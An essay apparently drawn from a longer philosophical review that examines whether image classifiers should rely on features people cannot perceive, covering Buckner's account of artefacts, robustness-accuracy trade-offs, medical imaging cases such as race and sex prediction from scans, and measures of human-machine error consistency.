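Buckner's main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the interactions along the chain are so complex that scientists had long relied on simplified models with limited accuracy. In its first prediction competition, the network AlphaFold beat the best of these models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that networks succeed at such tasks by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread over the whole chain that may be as hard for people to grasp as the faint patterns in photographs.

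The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support the first premise, but only for photographs like those in the training data. The second premise is too strong. A fragile feature can still be comprehensible, and the earlier experiments on people found a slight human sensitivity to adversarial patterns. If some of these patterns are traces of a dog's nose too faint for us to see, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggested, then networks are detecting familiar things unusually well. But the argument requires only that there are some features people can't use, and there very likely are.

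The third premise is correct, but a pragmatic defence can still favour one side. Our ancestors used their sense of similarity at dusk, in rain and in unfamiliar country, so selection tested it under far more varied conditions than a standard set of test photographs does. This is a reason to prefer it for recognising animals and fruit, but a much weaker one for X-rays or protein chains, which our ancestors never had to classify.

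Buckner also sees a drawback to relying on such features. If nobody can grasp them, explanations that use them will probably never give anyone the feeling of understanding that some philosophers consider essential to explanation. Buckner answers that an explanation can have other merits, such as precision, accuracy and a good fit with established theory, and that scientists could weigh these against the loss.

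### Artefacts

Buckner does not conclude that science should rely on a feature just because it predicts well. Most of the debate about adversarial examples had assumed that a pattern is either signal or noise. Buckner adds a third category, the artefact. An artefact is a pattern that the instrument or processing method helps to produce, and it may still be useful for prediction.

Lens flare is a familiar example. We can tell roughly where the sun is and how strong its light is from the bright streaks and discs in a photograph taken towards it. But the streaks and discs are not in the scene itself, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun. Flares rarely mislead us because we know how they arise.

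Perception can produce artefacts too. A migraine aura starts as a blind spot and spreads across the field of vision as a jagged, shimmering arc for 30 to 45 minutes. While living in Germany, Buckner had auras only when cycling through one particular forest, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. An aura was then a perfect sign that Buckner was in the forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

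The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical case. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up sine waves. For a signal that jumps between −1 and +1, the sum is

(4/π) · ( sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + … )

Just beside each jump, any finite sum of these waves rises to about 1.18 or higher, although the signal never exceeds 1. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump without removing it. The peak therefore locates the jump accurately but overstates the height of the signal by about 18%.

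Not every pattern that people can't see is an artefact. Many animals, including many birds, have four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three. Feathers that look dull to us may stand out to such a bird and help to explain why a mating display works. Buckner counts these colours as real features of the plumage, but admits that they complicate the distinction between real features and artefacts, because colour depends partly on the observer. A spectrometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, would detect the difference independently of any observer. We have no comparable check for most of the features that networks use.

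The category also depends on what someone wants to know. The director J. J. Abrams wanted lens flares in the 2009 film *Star Trek* to suggest a dazzlingly bright future, so they are part of the intended picture. But a viewer trying to follow what happens in the scene would still be wrong to take one for a weapon's beam.

### Testing one faint pattern

Buckner proposes three ways to find out whether a feature is an artefact: tracing how it arises, checking whether different methods find it, and intervening on it. A made-up case shows what each could establish. A network sorts photographs from an online shop into real and imitation leather, using a faint, fine-grained pattern that an attacker could erase within the usual limit on perturbation size. The pattern might come from pores in the hide. It might be electronic noise from one seller's camera, if that seller took most of the photographs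 of real leather. Or it might arise inside the network, from the way its layers sample the image.

Early image-generating networks produced pictures with faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to the step size of one operation and how it interacted with the data, then reduced them by changing the operation. For the leather network, researchers could retrain with a different step size and see whether the pattern still mattered. They could also photograph a blank grey card with the seller's camera. If the pattern appears in that photograph, it comes from the camera. Moving the camera closer to the leather would also help distinguish pores from electronic noise, because the pores would cover more pixels while the grain of the noise stayed the same size.

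**Comparing methods.** Sociologists often study the same question with several imperfect methods and trust an answer more if several of them give it. Buckner suggests doing the same with networks of different designs and settings. As Buckner points out, this works only if researchers know which choices to vary, so it depends on first tracing how features arise. The comparison also detects only some artefacts. If the pattern is camera noise, every competent network trained on the shop's photographs may find it, because all their data contains the noise.

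The same difficulty affects a much larger claim about agreement between networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They compared two networks by taking each item in a collection, finding its k nearest neighbours according to each network, and averaging the share that the two lists have in common:

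alignment = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in networks A and B. If k is 10 and the lists share six items on average, the score is 0.6. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision networks were more alike, and that better language models were more similar to vision networks. They suggest this is because all the data come from one world, and a network with many tasks to perform has fewer ways to represent that world well.

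If they are right, agreement between networks is some evidence that a feature is real. But large networks also share designs, training methods and much of their data, which could produce agreement by themselves. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, for example, attacks transferred because correlated inputs led the networks to compress their features in the same way. The scores between vision and language also reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open how much of the remaining gap is noise.

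A high overall score is also weak evidence about any one feature. Two networks could place the same handbags side by side because of their shape, while only one uses the faint pattern. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Attacks transferred poorly between networks trained with Li and colleagues' different methods, but a network trained without labels might not detect the pores in leather. A better comparison would vary the cameras, sellers and file formats as well as the networks, and include an instrument unrelated to machine learning, such as a microscope.

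**Intervening.** Buckner's last test draws on an old philosophical principle that real things have causal power. Medication might stop the cyclist's auras but would change nothing in the forest. By contrast, if scientists could make a protein fold in a chosen way by altering an interaction fingerprint, the fingerprint would be more than a by-product of their method.

For a classifier, it matters whether the intervention is on the photograph or on the object. Adding the faint pattern to a photograph of imitation leather may change the network's answer, but this shows only that the network uses the pattern. If sanding the pores off a real hide removes the pattern from new photographs, the pattern came from the surface. The hide is still leather, though, so a strict version of the test would reject the pores along with the aura. It would also reject a rash as evidence of measles, although a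 rash is good evidence, because covering it up doesn't cure the disease. Buckner allows that the requirement may be too strong for some sciences, which could accept a pattern that holds in many different situations.

Changing only the object doesn't separate artefacts from features either, because the flare disappears when the lamp goes out and the aura stops when the cyclist leaves the forest. Researchers have to change the object and the instrument separately:

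| Pattern | Change the object, keep the instrument | Keep the object, change the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Pores in leather | Disappears | Stays, if the new camera is sharp enough |
| Plumage colour | Disappears | Stays, if the new instrument can detect it |
| Lens flare | Disappears when the light goes out | Changes or disappears with another lens |
| Migraine aura | Disappears outside the forest | Disappears for most other cyclists |
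| Camera noise | Stays | Changes |

It is hard to tell whether the conditions in the upper rows hold. When a pattern vanishes with a new instrument, the old one may have created it, or the new one may be unable to detect it. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of how both instruments work, which is why Buckner wants a general theory of the artefacts that networks produce. Goh's distinction between ensembles and containments is a first step. Buckner sees little reason for scientists to keep containments, since their robust part predicts just as well alone.

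### Other accounts of natural kinds

Buckner takes from Quine the idea that natural features are the ones people find natural. Other philosophers use the term differently, some in ways that give human perception little role. Khalidi holds that natural kinds are the categories that science discovers, and defends this view partly by drawing on John Stuart Mill. Mill criticised Linnaeus for classifying plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, because plants with the same number have little else in common. He thought the members of a real kind should share many important properties that don't follow logically from one another. Scientists also revise their categories to fit what they find. Biologists first defined vertebrates by the spinal column, but now define them by common descent and include some animals that have no spinal column.

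On this account, we judge a faint pattern by what else it predicts. If objects with the pattern also absorb water, stretch and age in similar ways, the network has probably found a sign of a real kind. If the pattern predicts only the label "real leather" in one shop's photographs, we learn very little from it. Camera noise is a harder case. Pictures with the same noise share other properties, such as a seller and a period of time, so they form a real kind of photograph, though not a kind of material.

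Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and equates how natural a kind is with how projectible it is. If this is right, researchers don't need to ask separately whether a useful feature is real or alien, only how far it can be projected across new cameras, countries and years. The aura would rank very low, since it predicts one forest for one person. Lens flares would rank fairly high, because lenses produce them near bright lights all over the world. A highly projectible pattern can therefore still be an artefact, and someone who ranked features by projectibility alone would still need to know whether the pattern belonged to the scene or to the lens.

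In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) doubts that anything general can be said about such kinds. Following Goodman, Hacking argues that different kinds are relevant for different purposes. Even in biology, a classification may reflect the form and function of organisms or their evolutionary history. This view fits image classifiers better than it fits proteins. Four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are vehicles, which people designed and sorted for their own use, so nature does not determine where "truck" ends and "automobile" begins. The view also fits the leather example. Camera noise is an artefact to someone who wants to identify the material, but an investigator can use it to work out which camera took a photograph.

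## Whether human perception should limit what a classifier uses

If the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose and evidence for another, anyone who trains a classifier has to decide which patterns it may use. One simple policy is to follow human perception. This policy has two forms, and most arguments for it support only one of them.

### Two forms of the thesis

In the strong form, a classifier should use only salient features, the ones that people notice and rely on. In the weak form, it should not change its answer when an image changes in a way that would not change people's considered judgment, which is what they would say after looking for as long as they liked.

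The strong form limits the evidence a classifier may use, while the weak form limits the answers it may give, so a classifier can satisfy one and break the other. Suppose a network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Skin and outline are both salient, so the network may have used only evidence that people use, but it breaks the weak form because people would still say "cat". Another network might classify by outline and use a faint grain only to adjust its confidence. Using the grain breaks the strong form but not the weak one, because the adjustment is never large enough to change an answer.

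The weak form also differs from robustness within a perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. A classifier that changed its answer on those images when people did would lose robust accuracy but still satisfy the weak form. The weak form also covers changes far beyond any usual budget, such as stickers on a stop sign.

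Taken literally, the weak form is very demanding. A classifier would have to give the same answer for any two pictures that people judge the same way, because enough small alterations can turn any photograph into any other. If people can't tell real leather from imitation, the classifier wouldn't be allowed to either. The rest of this section uses a more reasonable version, which applies only where people have a definite judgment. "I can't tell" doesn't count as one.

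### Who decides what counts as a cat

One argument for the thesis starts from the meaning of the labels:

1. People's use of the word "cat" determines which pictures show a cat.
2. People apply the word by features they can see.
3. A classifier that uses other features is therefore not classifying cats, but something else that happens to overlap with them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because there can be good evidence for a label other than what makes it true. A tree is 200 years old if it started growing 200 years ago, but a forester can learn its age by counting its rings. Similarly, a faint pattern in an animal's fur could be good evidence that it is a cat, even if nobody calls an animal a cat because of that pattern.

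The second premise is doubtful too. People stop calling a realistic toy a cat once they pick it up, and they would accept a vet's opinion about an unfamiliar animal. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that words such as "gold" refer to a substance whose nature experts may have to discover. If "cat" works like this, people's own use of the word sometimes depends on things they can't see.

A defender can reply that a pattern is good evidence of an object only as long as the two occur together. An attacker who adds the faint pattern of a truck to a photograph of a dog separates them, so the pattern is misleading and the classifier should answer "dog". This reply is convincing, but it supports only the weak form, because it gives no reason to ignore the pattern in unaltered photographs.

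### Whether human features last longer

Another argument is that a designer should prefer the features people use because a classifier that relies on them is more likely to keep working with new cameras, places and seasons. People's sense of similarity has already held up under changing conditions during evolution, while researchers have usually tested a network's hidden features only on images much like the training images.

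Some evidence suggests that ignoring small changes to an image, as people do, helps a classifier when training data are scarce. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of images. With few images, adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore such changes, improved accuracy on unaltered test images, most clearly for handwritten digits. It apparently made up for some of the missing data. With the full training sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy.

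How visible a feature is to people is only a rough guide to how long it will last. A deer's antlers, for example, are easy to see but are shed every year. Designers can also test stability directly by collecting images from new places. Visibility is therefore a good reason to start with features people can see when such tests are impossible, but not to keep excluding an invisible feature that has passed them.

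### Attackers

If a network relies on features that people can't see, an attacker can change those features without anyone noticing. This is a reason to avoid such features wherever someone would gain from a wrong answer.

However, attackers can exploit visible features too, and many classifiers are rarely attacked. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a self-driving car mostly passes ordinary street signs. If robustness made the car worse at reading those signs, its designer might decide against robustness.

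Rare attacks may still be worth preventing, since attackers choose the cases where an error does the most damage. To prevent them, a classifier only has to ensure that hidden changes can't change its answer. It can still use a hidden feature whose weight is too small to change the answer, so this argument also supports the weak form but not the strong one.

### Overseers who cannot see the evidence

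The best argument for the strong form concerns the people who supervise a classifier:

1. People should be able to check a classifier's decisions when the decisions matter.
2. To check a decision, they have to check the evidence for it.
3. They can't check evidence that they can't perceive.

This argument applies even to a classifier that has made no mistakes so far. For example, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found in *Reading Race* that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally can't do. They warn that if a network used this ability to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images "would not be able to tell".

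The same problem affects explanations, so Ilyas and colleagues doubt that any explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network that uses features hidden from them. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" partly because of the ears but mostly because of a faint pattern. An explanation that highlights the ears makes sense to people but omits most of the reason, and an accurate one that displays the pattern looks like static. Ilyas and colleagues add that methods which force explanations to look sensible hide features the network uses.

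The second premise is too strong, because people can also check decisions by their results. Customs officers can't smell what a sniffer dog smells, but they can hide packages and count how many it finds. The third premise doesn't account for instruments. People may be able to see and describe a hidden pattern once a program has enlarged or exaggerated it, so a feature that means nothing to them now may become meaningful later.

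These objections weaken the argument without defeating it. A good record shows how often a classifier is right, but not whether it is right in a particular case. Officers can check the result by opening the suitcase, but a patient whom a network wrongly classifies as healthy may never get another test. Checks on results find only the problems that someone thought to look for. The argument is therefore strongest where errors are serious and nobody would discover them later.

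### A theorem about the cost

Following either form of the thesis may make a classifier less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in some problems no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

In their model, an image has one robust feature, x₁, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of images, and d weak features. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +η for one class and −η for the other. Suppose the classes are dog and truck, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature is then right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

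An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move this average for a dog from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The same change is far too small to reverse the sign of the robust feature.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this problem. If p is the share of images in which the robust feature is right, and a classifier's error rate on unaltered images is at most δ, then

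robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the factor p / (1 − p) is 19.

| Accuracy on unaltered images | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

Suppose there are 10,000 images of dogs and 10,000 of trucks. The robust feature wrongly indicates a dog in 500 of the trucks. It correctly indicates a dog in 9,500 of the dogs, but the attack makes their weak features look just like a truck's. The classifier therefore can't distinguish these attacked dogs from the 500 unusual trucks. If it is 99% accurate on each class, it can call at most 100 trucks dogs, which is a fifth of the 500. It will then recognise at most a fifth of the 9,500 attacked dogs, or 1,900 of the 10,000 dogs. More training data would not raise this limit, because the two groups would still be indistinguishable.

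Whether the robust classifier is the better choice depends on how common attacks are. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A fragile classifier that scores 99% on unaltered images and the maximum of 19% on attacked ones has the same overall accuracy if one image in 20 is attacked. If attacks are rarer than that, the fragile classifier makes fewer mistakes, though its mistakes may be more serious.

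The theorem matters less for everyday photographs than it may seem to. If people can use only the robust feature, their judgment is wrong for 5% of the images, so something other than their judgment must determine the label. For a label such as "cat", people's considered judgment is almost always right, so p should be close to 1. With p = 0.999, the factor is 999, and a classifier can be 99.9% accurate both with and without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues mention people as a possible counterexample to the trade-off, but note that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

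### Whether real images force the trade-off

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's comparison has a natural error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.3%. Boundary error would be unavoidable if images of different classes were very close together.

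Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances they found. Distance here is the largest difference between two images in any one pixel value, converted to the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance from a training image | Smallest distance from a test image |
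|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | about 26 steps | 188 steps | 207 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 54 steps | 56 steps |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 steps | 24 steps | 28 steps |
| Restricted ImageNet | about 1 step | 46 steps | 57 steps |

The figures for the last two collections leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every collection, the smallest distance is at least three times the usual budget, so no attack within the budget can turn one of these images into a training image of another class.

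Yang and colleagues proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change of size r. This classifier gives each image the class of the nearest possible image. It withstands these changes because a changed image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. The model of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't have this separation between classes, because its bell curves overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification isn't intrinsic, and attribute it to current training methods.

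Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements cover only the images in these collections, not every possible image. A more serious problem is that nobody can build the classifier in the proof, because that would require knowing every possible picture of a cat. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

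Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that a robust classifier can exist even when a program can't learn it from the training data. In their construction, each input has several large features, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. Each input also has a tiny feature whose sign matches the label. A program can classify perfectly using the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase it. With 22 large features, 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations, and once the tiny feature is erased, the program can only guess the labels of the rest. Its accuracy under attack is therefore less than 51% on average, even though the classes are far apart and a perfect robust classifier exists.

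This construction is extreme, since the rule that relates cats to their visible features is surely not arbitrary. But Prach and Lampert found signs of a milder version in real images. More training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found directions that contain very little of the variation in the images but still allow accurate classification. Robust networks can't use these directions the way ordinary networks can.

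For now, making a network robust usually makes it less accurate. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, under the usual ℓ∞ budget. Only two of 184 robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

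The strong form might reduce accuracy even if researchers solved these problems. If a hidden feature contains information that no visible feature does, a classifier that ignores it loses that information, no matter how good its training is.

### When the visible feature misleads

The features people use can also be bad evidence. In a standard chest X-ray, the beam passes from the patient's back to a plate in front of the chest. The heart lies near the front, close to the plate, so its shadow is roughly the right size. If the beam passes from front to back, as it often does for patients too ill to stand, the heart looks larger than it is. Aslani and colleagues (2022) warn in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* that networks trained to detect COVID-19 may simply have learned to distinguish the two views.

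The size of the heart's shadow is salient, since radiologists notice and use it, so the strong form would let a classifier rely on it in both views. The weak form handles this case better, because a radiologist who knows the view will adjust for it before reaching a considered judgment.

Considered judgments can also conflict. In 2015, people argued online about a photograph of a dress that some saw as blue and others as gold. Buckner explains that the color they saw depended on their visual systems' assumptions about the lighting. The weak form doesn't specify whose judgment a classifier should follow then, and people may still disagree after looking for longer.

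### Sex from photographs of the retina

Most of the labels so far have been ones that people can assign by looking. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients to predict facts from the patients' records. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the networks correctly identified which was which 97% of the time, although doctors had not thought that such photographs revealed a patient's sex.

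The result was the same for two groups of new patients, one mostly white and the other mostly Hispanic. But both groups came from the same programmes as the training images, so this was not a test on a wholly new source.

Under the strong form, this classifier would not be allowed to answer, because no feature that people readily notice indicates the patient's sex. The weak form doesn't apply, because people have no definite judgment to preserve. Neither form gives a good reason to reject the classifier, since anyone can check its answers against the records.

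The same study shows why such a classifier might be useful. A network predicted which patients would have a major problem such as a heart attack within five years, scoring 0.70 on the same ranking test, where guessing scores 0.5. A standard European risk calculator scored 0.72. The test included only 150 such events, so the network's figure is imprecise. But the predictions can be checked against what happened to the patients, whether or not anyone could have seen the signs in the photographs.

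Poplin and colleagues also tried to find out what the networks used. They mapped the regions that most influenced each prediction, and eye doctors looked for patterns in 100 of the maps without knowing what the networks were predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps are weak evidence of what the original networks used, because they came from separate, smaller networks and show only where a feature is.

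In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to reproduce medical images while preserving a classifier's answers. A program then searched for the generator settings that most changed those answers. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists compared pictures with one attribute increased or decreased and suggested what that attribute might be.

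The method revealed differences between men's and women's retinas that researchers had not known about. It also revealed misleading evidence in other tasks, linking eye make-up to predictions of low haemoglobin and underexposure of chest X-rays to predictions of abnormality. Make-up is much easier to see than the retinal differences were, so visibility alone would have been a poor way to choose which of these features to use. The method can't establish causes, and it finds only attributes that the generator can reproduce. But it shows that some hidden features can become visible to people, which weakens the overseer argument for excluding them permanently.

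### Race from X-rays

The X-ray case is harder because the hidden information could do harm. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues used patients' self-reported race as the label and treated race as a social category, not a biological one, in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), the published version of *Reading Race*. The label therefore depends on how patients describe themselves rather than on what a person sees in the X-ray.

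The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from a different source. Obvious explanations didn't account for these scores. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave at most 0.65. The networks also did well after a filter had removed so much from the images that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. One ninth of an image was usually almost as informative as the whole.

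A network trained on images with equal rates of disease scored only 0.75, so differences in disease may matter more than the other tests suggest. Balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from, which could have lowered the score.

Later studies suggest that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images or from other differences between patients. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a 2024 paper in Nature Communications which found that the settings used to take X-rays influence how well networks recognise race. Correcting for those settings reduced the tendency to miss disease in some groups. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well at new hospitals but not race, and their race predictions seemed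 to come from other known differences between the groups. The problem extends beyond images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that programs can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

A network can encode a patient's race without using it in a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed, and trained a new final layer to predict race. It scored 0.86, so the features contained information about race, but this doesn't show that the disease predictions depended on it. The concern that they might is still reasonable. According to Gichoya and colleagues, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that networks wrongly declared Black and female patients healthy more often than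 white and male patients.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares 117 chest X-ray models and finds no significant racial difference in how well any of them ranked patients with disease above patients without it. The tests could have missed moderate differences in ranking, since for a typical model, only a difference of at least 0.066 would have been significant. With one cut-off score for everyone, however, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at another. For these errors, changing the cut-off might help more than removing features.

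The weak form can't separate a harmful hidden feature from a life-saving one, because changing either leaves people's judgment the same. The weak form seems right to rule out a diagnosis that depends on race-related patterns in an X-ray. If someone could change only those patterns, a radiologist's diagnosis would stay the same, and so should the network's. But the weak form also rules out responding to a faint early sign of a tumour if radiologists confidently call the image healthy with or without the sign.

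A defender could define a considered judgment as what radiologists would say after seeing the biopsy results. That solves the problem, but it makes the standard the truth about the patient rather than human perception.

### Standards between the two extremes

If human perception is not always the right limit, we need another way to decide which features to allow, such as the classifier's purpose. Tsipras and colleagues say that which changes a classifier should ignore depends on the field, and Buckner makes a similar point about artefacts. A hospital diagnosing pneumonia should want a network to ignore race-related patterns, while a researcher studying unequal treatment may want to find them. The purpose determines which errors matter, but people still have to find out which features cause them. People with a stake in the same classifier may also have different purposes.

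A classifier could also be allowed to use any feature that is causally connected with what the label describes, whether or not people can see it. *Benchmarking bias* (2023) gives an example from breast imaging. Networks may do worse on dense breast tissue, which is more common among Asian and Black patients. Adjusting the predictions by density addresses the cause of these errors. Adjusting by race would raise the risk of false alarms for Asian and Black women with low-density tissue, and would still miss disease in white women with dense tissue.

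The table compares this standard with the two forms of the thesis.

| Feature and label | Strong form | Weak form | Causal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern an attacker adds to a dog, for "truck" | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
| Hidden retinal differences, for sex | Excludes | No verdict | Probably allows |
| Heart's shadow in a front-to-back X-ray, for "enlarged heart" | Allows | Allows only after correction for the view | Allows only after correction for the view |
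| Race-related pattern, for "pneumonia" | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes, unless the disease affects it |
| Early sign of a tumour that radiologists miss, for "cancer" | Excludes | Excludes if they are confident | Allows |

The causal standard gives the most plausible verdicts, but it is the hardest to apply. Researchers need experiments or detailed knowledge of how the images arise, and they have neither for most of a network's features. The standard could also exclude useful evidence when little is at stake. For example, if someone only wants to sort holiday photographs, it hardly matters that a network recognises ships partly by the water.

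A third option is to ask who or what determines the correct label. If the label describes how a picture looks to people, their considered judgment is the standard, and the weak form follows almost directly. For a patient's sex or a future heart attack, human perception is only one source of evidence, and designers should test a classifier against records or outcomes. For self-reported race, the patient's answer determines the label, even if a radiologist disagrees.

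The labels in a dataset may not come from the source that ought to determine them. Whether a patient has pneumonia depends on the state of their lungs, but programs extracted many of the disease labels in the large X-ray collections from radiologists' written reports. A network trained on these labels learns to predict what a radiologist would write, including the mistakes. Human perception therefore limits the network through its labels, even if nobody restricts the features it can use. Labels from laboratory tests or the later course of the illness would remove that limit, but a radiologist could then no longer check every answer by looking at the image.

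## Measuring agreement between human and machine perception

For some labels, people's considered judgment is the right standard, and a designer who wants a classifier to meet it has to measure how closely the classifier agrees with people. Some researchers compare the answers people and networks give, while others compare a network's internal representations with human similarity judgments or brain activity. A network can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the claim that it "sees like a person" means little until we know which measure supports it.

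### Accuracy on distorted images

The simplest test is to show people and networks the same pictures and count the correct answers. Ordinary photographs are too easy for this, because both get nearly all of them right. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) therefore used 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures and pictures with very low contrast. Ninety people took part. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further visual processing, and then assigned the image to one of 16 categories. The researchers then gave the same images to 52 networks.

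The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets. Extra training data helped more than a newer design. *LAION-C* (2025) describes newer distortions for networks trained on web-scale collections. The best networks match or slightly surpass people on these too, and networks typically do better than people when the distortion covers part of the object or changes the brightness.

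The 2021 tests compare networks with people's first impressions. Geirhos and colleagues kept the viewing time short because most networks process an image in a single pass, and they note that people might do better with more time. Accuracy also does not show which images an observer gets wrong, so two observers who are both right 75% of the time may fail on completely different pictures.

### Error consistency

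Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that compares errors image by image. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will agree by chance on this share of the images:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, or kappa (κ), is how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

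κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. By chance they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of the images. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. Each makes ten errors, and they share four of the images they get wrong, compared with one expected by chance. Most of the 88% agreement comes from easy images that both classify correctly.

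Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the agreement. In the example, the network behaves as if it copied a third of the person's answers and worked out the rest independently.

*Beyond accuracy* reports these averages for cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant:

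| Pair of observers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made errors that were very close to those of a ResNet-50 and hardly resembled people's, although it has feedback connections inspired by the brain. Its designers had called it the best current model of the visual pathway primates use to recognise objects.

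Results from the 2021 tests were more mixed. On sketches, silhouettes, outlines, cue-conflict images and blurred images, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. Some networks trained on very large datasets, including CLIP, came close to people on sketches. On the other 12 image sets, where networks were often more accurate than people, the more accurate networks didn't make more human-like errors.

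Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and a network takes it for a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. A separate measure, misclassification agreement, records how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. Even identical answers would not prove that two observers work the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this to two sorting algorithms that produce the same list by different steps. A low kappa is therefore stronger evidence that two observers work differently than a high kappa is that they work the same way.

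### When kappa misleads

A network can also get a low kappa because it is much more accurate than the person it is compared with. Suppose a person is right on 75% of the images and a network on 95%. Even if the person misses every image that the network misses, they agree on only 80% of the images. Chance agreement is 72.5%, so kappa can't exceed (0.80 − 0.725)/(1 − 0.725), or about 0.27. Two people with equal accuracy could reach 1. If the network makes no errors, kappa is zero whatever the person does. Klein and colleagues found many such mismatches in accuracy between people and networks in the 2021 comparisons, and smaller ones between people.

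Kappa is also noisy. With 400 images, its 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and networks in the 2021 tests. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to the published scores, the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks did not. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. By this standard, AlexNet's small lead over CORnet-S in the table shouldn't count for much, but the much larger gap between two people and any of these networks should still be taken seriously.

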